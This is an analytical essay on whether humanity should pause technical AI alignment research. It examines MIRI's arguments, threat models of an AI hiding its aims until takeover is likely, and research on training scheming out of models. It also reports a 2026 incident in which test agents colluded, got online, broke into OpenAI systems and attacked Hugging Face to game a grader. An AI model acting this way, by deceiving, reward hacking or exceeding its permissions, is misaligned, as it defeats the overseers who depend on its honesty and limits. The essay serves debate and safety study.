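# Should humanity hold off on technical AI alignment research? The argument for waiting and the case against a moratorium

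## What is being proposed, and who holds it?

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. The systems are mostly large language models, and much of the work is fairly mundane. Researchers train models to be honest and not to earn reward by only appearing to finish a task. They trace which structures inside a trained network produce which behaviours (mechanistic interpretability), and they provoke models into misbehaving in tests to find faults early (red teaming). Few people do this work. A commenter on *PSA*, a post whose full title claims that almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment, put the number at a few hundred, and added that far more of the investment had gone into incremental improvements than into methods that would hold up at any level of capability.

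Some people consider alignment urgent because of superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but the leading companies openly aim at AI that can do anything a human can do, according to *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit that took up the alignment problem around 2003, thinks that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Its reasoning is roughly that engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing them rule by rule, so nobody chooses a system's aims in detail or can simply read them off. A system much cleverer than its makers, with aims that leave no room for them, could take control of events. Engineers could not learn from this failure, as they ordinarily do, because it would kill them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who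 co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Most researchers who worry about AI do not go so far. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, describes them as much less convinced that a single system will rapidly gain the power to defeat all of humanity. Even *AI 2027*, a fairly extreme scenario, predicts several competing systems that grow more dangerous over years, with plenty of chances to catch them misbehaving. A review in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and security, finds the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. But the proposal to hold off on alignment research is based on MIRI's view and makes little sense without it.

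A research moratorium is a voluntary or legal halt to technical alignment research. A development ban is a halt to building more capable AI, and it may leave alignment research free to continue. The same companies often do both kinds of work, but someone can favour halting one without the other. Yudkowsky proposed a development ban in *TIME* in 2023 when he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. A supporter of such a ban may well want more alignment research while the ban is in force.

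### A footnote from January 2024

The plainest statement of the case for holding off is footnote 3 of MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, published in January 2024. Bourgon reports that Soares and Yudkowsky both believe humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They think humanity should instead pursue cognitive enhancement and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Bourgon's example of enhancement is uploading, or running a detailed emulation of a particular human brain on a computer. The broader term, human augmentation, covers raising human cognitive ability by uploading or by genetic, neural or other biological means.

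The body of the same post sets out three objectives for MIRI: an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, public communication, and a portfolio of research that includes technical alignment. Bourgon writes that policy and communications would probably take priority, but that MIRI was continuing its alignment programs and expanding the research team. MIRI was therefore committing to continue work that, according to the same post, its two best-known people thought humanity should not be doing.

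The body and the footnote identify different shortages, so the position is less confused than it looks. In the body, the shortage is of time. MIRI had launched an engineering-heavy research push in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". Most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll in autumn 2023 on when human-level AI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. On this account, alignment work is unlikely to succeed unless governments give the field more time. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, explains MIRI's change of strategy the same way, citing growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope for agreements to stop frontier development for a very long time.

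According to footnote 3, alignment research is limited by researchers' ability, which changes the purpose of a development ban. If researchers lack time, a ban makes their work more valuable, since each year of delay is another year in which it might succeed. If they lack ability, extra years of work by the same people would do rather little, and a ban is useful mainly because it gives time for human intelligence augmentation. Nothing in the body of the post gives a reason to accept the footnote's claim.

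In footnote 2, Bourgon describes a proposal by Soares that researchers stop trying to build human-level AI from scratch and turn to brain emulation or cognitive enhancement, partly because regulators would find it easier to recognise success in those fields. Bourgon also says that MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, so for these people holding off means delaying superintelligence rather than giving it up.

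In footnote 4, Lisa Thiergart, who then managed MIRI's research program, objected to ranking policy and communications above research. She accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage over the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical staff and more work on things regulators could use, such as safety standards. She also expected more from persuading decision makers inside the AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years. Her objection was about how MIRI should direct its effort. It does not answer footnote 3, because she did not address whether unenhanced humans are clever enough to solve alignment.

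### Four claims that people run together

At least four claims are in play here, and they differ a good deal in strength:

1. Humans without enhancement will fail to align a superintelligence.
2. A particular organisation should put its effort into something other than alignment research.
3. Individual researchers should stop doing alignment research.
4. Governments should prohibit alignment research.

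None of these implies the next. A person can expect the research to fail and still think it worth trying, because the chance of success is not quite zero or because a partial solution would be useful. An organisation can leave a field because others do the work better. And a lot of research is a poor use of a career, yet the law should not restrict it.

Soares and Yudkowsky clearly believe that unaided humans will fail to solve alignment, or something very near that. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they say that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable, but that humans look nowhere close to solving it and that a person's belief that he has a solution is poor evidence that he has one. MIRI as an organisation has committed itself to the weaker claim that the field is very unlikely to succeed quickly enough, and Bourgon notes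 in footnote 3 that hopes vary among the staff. Others reject the prediction. One commenter under the 2024 update thought unenhanced humans might solve the problem within ten years. Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks alignment is "much easier than expected" because people can fail at it many times and recover.

The claim about an organisation's effort is MIRI's own policy, and MIRI has kept to it. In its year-end update, MIRI (2024) said it had scaled back its alignment program in late 2020 and 2021, and judged that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. A year later, MIRI (2025) still reported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a category that also covers most of its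 governance work. In *Announcing* (2026), its June update, MIRI reported six new papers by its technical governance team. MIRI did not tell everyone else to leave alignment research. In the 2024 update, Bourgon mentions that MIRI helped set up a shared workspace for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and other groups, and often directs researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood.

It is harder to tell whether anyone holds that individuals should stop. Read literally, footnote 3 implies that they should, because if humanity should not be attempting technical alignment, no particular human should be either. Yudkowsky has come close to saying so. In an online exchange, he said his message to humanity was "back off and augment", as opposed to backing off to solve the problem with a clever theory. When Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked how augmented people would go about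 it, he answered that he had guesses but that any group still needing his hints should "wait and augment harder". This advice to stop, or at least to wait, applies to nearly everyone now working in the field.

The 2025 supplement is milder. In it, Soares and Yudkowsky present augmentation as the most promising of several options, say it is very uncertain whether it would work, and recommend that humanity look into other routes that do not go through AI. They do not ask anyone to stop alignment research, by choice or by law. Their urgent demand is a shutdown of frontier AI development, which they say readers can support even if they dislike augmentation. They want the shutdown first because augmented researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against companies already building AI. This amounts to a reply to a reader who had asked early on, under the Effective Altruism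 Forum copy of MIRI's 2024 update, why, given footnote 3, marginal effort should go to halting AI and not to speeding up enhancement. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Soares was still arguing against building superintelligence when he spoke at Harvard in March 2026.

More people hold a narrower version of the advice to individuals. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on whether to take a job at a frontier AI company, says that one more researcher there would not substantially improve the odds, and warns that a contract might stop that researcher from taking any important insight elsewhere. These are reasons to avoid certain employers, and an alignment researcher at a university or an independent group could accept both and continue working.

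Gretta Duleba's career is evidence against reading footnote 3 as the settled opinion of MIRI's circle. She ran MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half, then supported Yudkowsky through the writing and launch of the book. On 1 January 2026, she began working full time on technical alignment research (Duleba 2026, *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*). She had left MIRI on good terms by the time a reader expressed surprise that it put any effort into such work. She replied that MIRI had never stopped, because nobody there wants to halt AI research forever and so "we're going to need a technical alignment solution".

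No person or organisation named in this section defends a law against alignment research. The nearest candidate is a treaty proposal from MIRI's governance team. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and "restrict research". The summary of his talk does not specify which research, and a broad enough restriction could cover some alignment work. But one of Scher's reasons for the treaty is that the world needs time to develop safe AI practices, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on alignment research.

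PauseAI US, a campaign group that asks Congress to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development, told volunteers at its 2026 conference in Washington that it "cautiously" supports some technical safety work. This position is far from a call for a moratorium on the research. An attendee who works at MIRI, speaking for himself, understood the group to be cautious because it suspects that some work sold as safety is really capabilities work, and that some depends too heavily on the AI companies for computing power and access to models. He himself supported many forms of alignment work but expected most of them to fail.

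### What a case for a research moratorium would need

The proposal to halt all alignment research is therefore more an extrapolation from what people have said than a summary of it. It is still worth testing, because footnote 3 points toward it and someone may yet propose it. The case would need three premises: that present-day humans cannot succeed, that humanity can actually wait for smarter successors, and that trying in the meantime does harm.

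A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let *w* be the probability that waiting ends well if nobody does alignment research in the meantime. Suppose that doing the research lowers this probability by *d*. Suppose also that, where waiting fails, the research rescues the situation anyway with probability *p*. The chance of a good outcome with research is then (*w* − *d*) + (1 − *w* + *d*)*p*, and without research it is simply *w*. The moratorium improves the odds only if

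*d* > (1 − *w* + *d*) × *p*.

In an invented example, waiting has a 20% chance of working, and research would cut that by one percentage point. A moratorium then helps only if research has less than about a 1.2% chance of rescuing the situation when waiting fails. If waiting has a 90% chance of working and research still cuts it by one point, the threshold rises to about 9%. The model is crude, and it favors the moratorium by leaving out any benefit of research short of a rescue.

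Under the inequality, pessimism about human ability is not enough to justify a moratorium. Suppose the research is hopeless, so *p* is zero. If *d* is also zero, the research wastes talented people's time, which is a reason to offer them other work, but a moratorium gains nothing. If *w* is zero, because no government will stop the companies and no augmented researchers will arrive in time, there is nothing for the research to damage or for a moratorium to protect.

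So the premise about harm has to be true, and it needs an explanation of how research meant to make AI safer could make things worse. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes two ways this could happen. Safety research can make AI systems better at doing what their owners want, which is a gain in capability. Some safety research also needs new capabilities before it can begin. For instance, a system that learns human values from examples may require a very good model of human psychology. Whether such effects are large enough to outweigh even a small chance of success is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between kinds of alignment research.

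## Are unaided humans unable to align a superintelligence?

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that they are in the part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that recommends augmentation. They do not set the argument out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Nobody is close to solving alignment.
2. When present-day researchers believe they have a solution, their belief is only weakly correlated with their having one.
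3. In most of science this does little lasting harm, because failed attempts are cheap and show researchers that they were wrong.
4. A failed attempt at superintelligence kills everyone, so nobody learns from it.
5. Handing the problem to AI does not help, because an AI able to solve it would be dangerous and people could not check its answer.
6. So if people of present ability build a superintelligence, they will very probably do it in the mistaken belief that they have aligned it.

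### The alchemists

The argument depends mostly on the claim about belief, which Soares and Yudkowsky support with the history of alchemy. They say that believing you can turn lead into gold should feel different from knowing how to do it with nuclear physics, but the alchemists could not tell the two apart and reliably fooled themselves. Modern scientists, they add, also cling to their theories until the evidence is overwhelming, and sometimes after that. They attribute this to humans as a class being "insufficiently savvy, careful, and self-aware", not to a law of nature.

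A bit of probability shows what the claim amounts to. Suppose that a fraction *b* of proposed alignment schemes are sound. Researchers come to believe in a sound scheme with probability *s* and in an unsound one with probability *f*. The chance that a scheme they believe in is sound is then

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of schemes are sound, and that researchers believe in 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. A scheme they believe in then has about a 1.5% chance of being sound, hardly better than one picked at random. If they believed in only 1% of the unsound schemes, the chance would be about 48%. So an opponent of the argument can try to show that sound schemes are more common than Soares and Yudkowsky think, or that researchers can learn to reject more of the unsound ones.

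Alchemy is an extreme example, because no chemical process turns lead into gold and every alchemist who believed in his method was bound to be wrong. Its history shows that intelligent people can believe in false methods for centuries, but not how often modern researchers make the same mistake, which Soares and Yudkowsky don't measure. Chemistry also grew out of alchemy without any improvement in the human brain. Chemists weighed things carefully, published their procedures and repeated one another's experiments. Soares and Yudkowsky can answer that this depended on experiments that failed harmlessly, so the main dispute is whether alignment researchers can run such experiments.

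### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out the problem of the fatal experiment in *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's long 2022 list of reasons for expecting disaster. Engineers must get alignment right on what he calls the first critical try, the first time they operate an AI intelligent enough that it would kill everybody if it were unaligned. An AI could reach that level by, for example, becoming able to design destructive nanotechnology and pay an unwitting person to assemble the first stage, or to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky accepts that engineers can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand. But they cannot learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error, and he thinks practically all of the danger comes from this.

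Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful AI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think the solution has to be complicated. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He draws a comparison with activation functions, a component of neural networks. For decades most researchers used sigmoids, which are fiddly and pass training signals poorly through many layers. Then they switched to a function that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and it worked much better. Yudkowsky expects people to attempt the first superintelligence with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody will yet know which simple ideas work.

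Yudkowsky blames the difficulty less on human stupidity than on two constraints: time is limited, because other developers will soon build the same thing, and there are no second chances. He says that either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. But he does not claim that any of the difficulties would defeat "merely human science and engineering" given a hundred years and unlimited retries. A development ban could provide the hundred years but not the retries. Soares and Yudkowsky later hoped that augmented researchers would make up for the lack of retries by being right the first time.

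Soares and Yudkowsky cite Einstein as evidence that a person can reach a correct theory mostly by reasoning. He worked out general relativity from rather little evidence, long before engineers put clocks in orbit and observed the drift it predicts. They concede that such scientists are rare even among the best, and suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might do this reliably.

The example is awkward for Soares and Yudkowsky because Einstein had no augmentation. If even a few unaided people have the ability, humans as a class do not lack it. But the example is also awkward for their opponents. In 1913 Einstein published an earlier version of general relativity with the wrong equations, and he defended it until late 1915. He found the mistake without any new experiment, which fits what Soares and Yudkowsky say about the power of thought. But for about two years his confidence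 was a poor guide to the truth, which was tolerable in physics because a wrong theory of gravity does not kill anyone.

### How much does failure so far prove?

Very few people have seriously tried to align a superintelligence. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update guessed that 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar intellectual backgrounds. An older estimate, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, is that the field had a few hundred researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. Most of those few hundred were probably not working on superintelligence. *PSA* gives a short list of those working on it now, starting with the Alignment Research Center, Sequent (a newly announced group), and parts of Google DeepMind.

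Suppose each original attempt had an independent 2% chance of success. Twenty attempts would then all fail about two times in three, so twenty failures are only weak evidence that the problem is hopeless rather than one that a hundred more attempts would probably solve. They do count against the problem being easy, because if each attempt had a 10% chance, all twenty would fail only about one time in eight. If the twenty people shared the same wrong assumptions, their failures are weaker evidence than twenty independent failures would be.

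Soares and Yudkowsky partially reply to this in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of the supplement. They write that a real solution would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that scientists have made only a little progress towards this in seventy years. That is a much longer record of failure than the work of 20 people. But most AI researchers in those years wanted machines that worked, and often got them without understanding why they worked, so it is hard to count this as seventy years of trying to solve alignment.

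Yudkowsky's own *AGI Ruin* gives the objection some support. It describes a surviving world in which half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead "and made real progress there". If these ordinary, unaided humans could have made real progress, then the failure so far is at least partly due to a shortage of able people working on the problem, which a society can fix without waiting for smarter people to be born.

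The better reply is that more attempts do not help if nobody can pick out the good ones. In MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress", and that a billion dollars would mostly buy noise. On the invented figures used earlier, a hundred new attempts with a 2% success rate would produce two sound schemes on average, along with about 59 unsound ones that their inventors believed in. The objection that there have been few attempts is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks that humans cannot find a solution, but a weak one to anyone who thinks that they would not recognise it.

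The same commenter also argues that a field can look stuck until someone drops a bad assumption. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the main ideas of special relativity, but it was Einstein who took the last step in 1905. The commenter says that Einstein, like Newton and Darwin, seemed to be doing something odd until the result appeared. On this view, MIRI may be mistaking the limits of its own concepts for the limits of human thought.

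This is a fair warning against predicting the future from the recent past, but it is a weak forecast, because we remember sudden breakthroughs and forget the fields that had none. The ether story also supports Soares and Yudkowsky at least as much as it supports the commenter. The best physicists of the time were confident and wrong, and Lorentz and Poincaré kept their old ideas of space and time even after Einstein had published. A breakthrough in alignment could come just as suddenly, and experts might reject it for years while trusting something else.

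The alchemist argument also applies to pessimists, since they are human too. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, commented under MIRI's update that in 2011 he had thought the organisation overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and that he now suspected it of overconfidence about how hard alignment is. He put the chance of doom from alignment failure at about 50%, which he considered more than enough to justify a pause. If judgement in this field is generally unreliable, I do not see how MIRI's supporters can exempt their own. They can say that people who wrongly believe they have a solution may lose everything, while those who wrongly believe they have none lose time. This is a strong reason to demand a lot of evidence before building a superintelligence, but it does not make failure any more probable.

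### Training researchers and checking their work

Another commenter under the update pointed out that people routinely spend three or four years on a bachelor's degree and two more on a master's, but nobody has tried an intensive alignment programme of that length. Perhaps someone should try one before everyone gives up.

Soares and Yudkowsky want augmentation to cure people of rationalising, confirmation bias, and expecting clever ideas to work when they do not. These sound at least partly like bad habits, which people can sometimes unlearn. Training people out of them would cost little compared with the alternatives, and the supplement contains no argument that only a change in biology would cure them.

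Engineering students learn judgement because someone can mark their work or because their model bridge collapses. The programme would lack this feedback because nobody can yet mark a proposed solution to superintelligent alignment, and long training under mistaken teachers would only entrench their mistakes. The organisers could partly address this with problems whose answers they know. They might plant hidden faults in an AI system and see whether students find them, or have students predict the results of experiments and keep score. Nobody knows whether skill at these exercises would carry over to the real problem. Until someone tries such a programme, we know only that people with the present training have not aligned a superintelligence, not that unaided humans cannot.

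A more common objection is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. If alignment is like that, researchers who could never find the solution might still recognise it, whether it came from a lone genius or from an AI.

Soares and Yudkowsky deny that alignment is like that. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that alignment researchers have not shown that they can tell good plans from bad ones, even with years to think and nobody trying to fool them. The problem would be worse if an AI wrote the plans, because developers could keep asking for new versions until they got one too complicated for them to find the flaw in. Their evidence is partly circular, since the plans they cite as bad are bad in their own judgment. This doesn't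 defeat their argument, because experts have disagreed for years about whether the leading approaches would work on a superintelligence, and a good many of them are confidently wrong, whichever side is right.

They also have an example of an easy check that did not help. At a thousand guesses a second, a computer would need about three days to find a typical short password full of odd symbols, and about 550 years to find one made of four random common words. Anyone can do this arithmetic, and the man who wrote the American guidelines recommending the symbols apologised in 2017, but banks still required them in 2025.

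In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody could inspect a superintelligence's proposed action and work out whether the results would be good, because it would consider options that people never think of and act in a world they don't fully understand. This seems to me a sound argument against approving a superintelligence's plans one by one. It is less convincing as an argument against checking an alignment method before anyone switches the machine on, since reviewers can examine the method's assumptions, look for counterexamples and run experiments on smaller systems.

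How much that would help them depends on the kind of work. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a lot of alignment research is much like normal science, which people have a pretty good record of evaluating. Some of it is conceptual, and people evaluate that mainly by thinking about it, which is a comparatively weak test. So for much of the field, checking answers is probably easier than finding them. But the most important conceptual question is whether a method that works on weak systems will work on a system that could kill everyone, and reviewers have the least basis for judging the answer to that question.

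### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that people will have many chances to learn from alignment failures, though he admits that they might waste all of them. AI capabilities have grown fast but continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times, so he expects no single day on which a harmless assistant becomes a system that destroys the world. If alignment methods are failing, he thinks people will see accidents of increasing size long before one that kills everyone. He calls the opposing view "anti empirical" because it seems that no success with present systems could change its holders' minds. Collier drew a similar conclusion in the Asterisk review of the book, and *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal, treats it as one of the review's two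 main criticisms.

Yudkowsky replied under Barak's post that gradual progress does not remove the problem, because people can observe their failures only up to the point where "failure kills the observer". Even if they pass that point gradually, they must then rely on methods they tested only before it. The supplement, which a commenter on *A non-review* quoted at length, compares this to testing your co-worker Bob as mock dictator of a town before deciding whether to make him dictator of the country. He behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so you have learned little about what he will do when he commands the army.

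One of the sceptics answered that the two situations might still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a good answer to the bare claim that conditions will be different, since they always are. But a machine has no reason to behave differently in Australia. An AI with hidden aims would have a reason to behave well while people could stop it and badly once they could not, so the difference between the test and real use would change the result.

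The answer now depends on whether such an AI would reveal itself early. Barak thinks it would, because he finds it unlikely that a model would develop covert aims, care about nothing short of taking over the world, and wait for a later model to do it. There will also be many copies of many models from several companies, and some of them should reveal themselves by mistake.

Another commenter worked through a case in which none of this helps. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will make an attempt once it estimates that chance at 23%. Researchers see nothing wrong for 22 days, and on day 23 the AI makes its attempt. A careful company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18, and then study what went wrong. But the company would have to take an 18% risk of a successful takeover to learn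 this. If the AI waits until it is 99% sure, the same trick would provoke an attempt when its real chance of success is 94%.

The case is artificial, and Barak objected that it assumes a single AI that cares only about escape and conquest. Another commenter made the point without that assumption. If AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their aims, and takeover requires much more ability than that, then researchers can study only the AIs that are bad at hiding, which may differ from those capable of takeover. Barak agreed that such deception is among the harder things to study, but still expected useful insights from current and upcoming models.

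The earlier formula, with the same invented figures, gives an idea of how much hidden faults matter. Suppose that tests on weaker systems expose every fault except those that appear only when an AI can really take over. If 30% of unsound schemes have only these hidden faults, a scheme that passes all the tests and that researchers believe in has about a 5% chance of being sound. If the proportion is 1%, the chance is about 60%. Nobody knows the true proportion. Experiments on current models can show how well researchers find and fix visible faults, but they cannot directly measure how many schemes have only hidden ones.

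The speed of AI progress matters too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Barak that he expects progress to be continuous but still too fast for useful warnings. He does not expect an AI to seize its company's data centre and get caught before some other AI succeeds for good. If he expected this to happen repeatedly, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful. Slower progress would allow more of these failed takeovers and more time to study each one.

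I think Yudkowsky is right that some part of any alignment method must go untested until it matters, but he has not shown that the fatal fault is usually in that part. His argument justifies seriously fearing failure and refusing to build a superintelligence on a researcher's assurance alone, but it does not come close to showing that unaided humans cannot align one.

### From "will probably fail" to "should not try"

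Even if it did, and unaided humans had only a 1% chance of solving alignment, they could still reasonably keep trying. MIRI's 2024 update, which contains footnote 3, says in its main text that "It would be a mistake to give up".

The gap exists because "trying to align a superintelligence" can mean either working out how to do it or building one and hoping that the method works. The critical try that Yudkowsky fears is building one. A researcher who spends thirty years on a false theory of alignment, but never runs a dangerous system, wastes only time and funders' money. The alchemist argument is an excellent reason to distrust that researcher's announcement of success, and it most naturally supports a ban on development.

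The supplement even describes unaided people who succeed at the first attempt. Soares and Yudkowsky say that designers of space probes cannot fully test their craft in the conditions that count, but occasionally get it right when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories. They say that AI clearly lacks such theories. But unaided humans developed the theories behind space probes through research.

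Even if unaided humans would probably fail to align a superintelligence, the case for a research moratorium still needs the other two premises from the previous section, that humanity can wait for smarter successors and that research does harm in the meantime. In that section's inequality, everything Soares and Yudkowsky say about human judgement bears on *p*, the chance that research rescues humanity, and has almost no bearing on *d*, the damage research does.

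Predictions of failure may also lower *p*. One commenter under MIRI's update complained that the organisation's "giving up" had severely demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Another also found it demoralising, but replied that people should do what they think works and not pretend in order to encourage others. The second commenter is surely right about honesty, but if only 10 or 20 people have ever tried an original approach, persuading a few more not to start could make a noticeable difference.

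The comparison with alchemists does suggest one way research could do damage. A hundred new attempts might produce dozens of confident but mistaken inventors, and a government or company that would otherwise have held back might trust one of them and build a superintelligence. This could happen only if the lack of a convincing solution is currently holding somebody back. By Soares and Yudkowsky's own account it is not, because the companies are already pressing ahead with plans that are little more than vague aspirations.

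## What does the record of alignment research show?

Researchers have run many experiments on weaker AI systems. When they try to remove a known fault from a model, they can usually reduce it a lot, at least by the measure they chose beforehand. Yet in 2026 a leading AI company had a serious accident, and a main cause was a fault that researchers had known about for a decade.

### Training models not to scheme

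An AI model schemes if it pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other aim. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train this out of two OpenAI models. Nobody can observe a secret aim directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports covert actions by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and by models from Google and Anthropic.

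They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short list of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse a task and alert someone if it cannot comply. If developers only punish a model for each lie they catch, it may learn to lie more carefully. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from a principle would also apply it in situations its training had not covered. To find out, other researchers independently built more than 180 test situations, grouped into 26 evaluations. In these tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

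The thirtyfold reduction, measured in unfamiliar situations, is a success for present-day researchers. But on conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two results differently, so they are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. One possible reason is that the trained models had also become better at recognising tests, and models behave better when they recognise one. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore disappear in real use.

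OpenAI acknowledges that after such training, a model may have stopped scheming or may have learned to hide it better, and that the two look the same from outside. This is the problem of hidden faults described earlier, but in a model too weak for it to matter much yet which is true.

### Automated researchers against 28 people

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could do this kind of repair themselves. They chose ten faults, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the user wanted).

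For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, and tried again after seeing the other agents' results. The rules forbade training the small model on the agent's own answers or on those of any stronger model.

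The score measures how much of the distance to perfection a method covers. On each of three to five benchmarks it is

(*score after training* − *score before*) / (1 − *score before*),

so a model that rises from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that neglects one of them. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, an ordinary average would give it 55%, but the geometric mean gives it about 32%. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

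According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The methods also improved results for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used Petri, a tool that automatically puts a model through adversarial conversations, and found improvements for almost every fault and length of conversation.

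For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They produced 30 ideas covering seven faults, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, every human idea either scored no higher than zero or failed the check on general abilities.

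The contest was uneven, though. The people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, which also selects for luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. In Anthropic's most striking result, on deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. Testing 150 methods should work better than thinking for a day, but the agents also cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

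Where the agents got their ideas matters more to the question of human ability. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%, though this rests on single runs. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, but agents without one had read the same human literature. Present-day people had invented the basic techniques and built the tests before any agent started work. Human ability does not seem to be the obstacle to fixing faults that people can already measure.

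The last condition is important, and the study's title now reflects it. The original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later one drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized". Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark for agents to improve against, because the faults are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one.

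### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Instead they found ways to communicate and get online, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for solutions to their test. Outside investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents made contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

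OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns of misbehaviour: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Training had probably made the misbehaviour worse. Elaborate cheating became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and the training then reinforced it. The attack was also unnecessary for most of the agents, which already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found it.

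Reward hacking is one of the ten faults that Chen's agents reduced, but they reduced it in a model with about two billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. A model that works on a task for days and can break into computers has many more ways to cheat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that harder faults may appear only during work lasting days, which half-hour training runs cannot reproduce.

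Some of the details are more encouraging. The agents ran without many of the protections in OpenAI's released products. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by more than a factor of 100. Some agents also refused to join the attack, and a few acted to stop others from transferring private data. So the models had some scruples, but about 700 other agents ignored them, which makes those scruples a weak basis for safety.

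OpenAI responded partly with more alignment research. It is training agents to stop safely when a task is broken, to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

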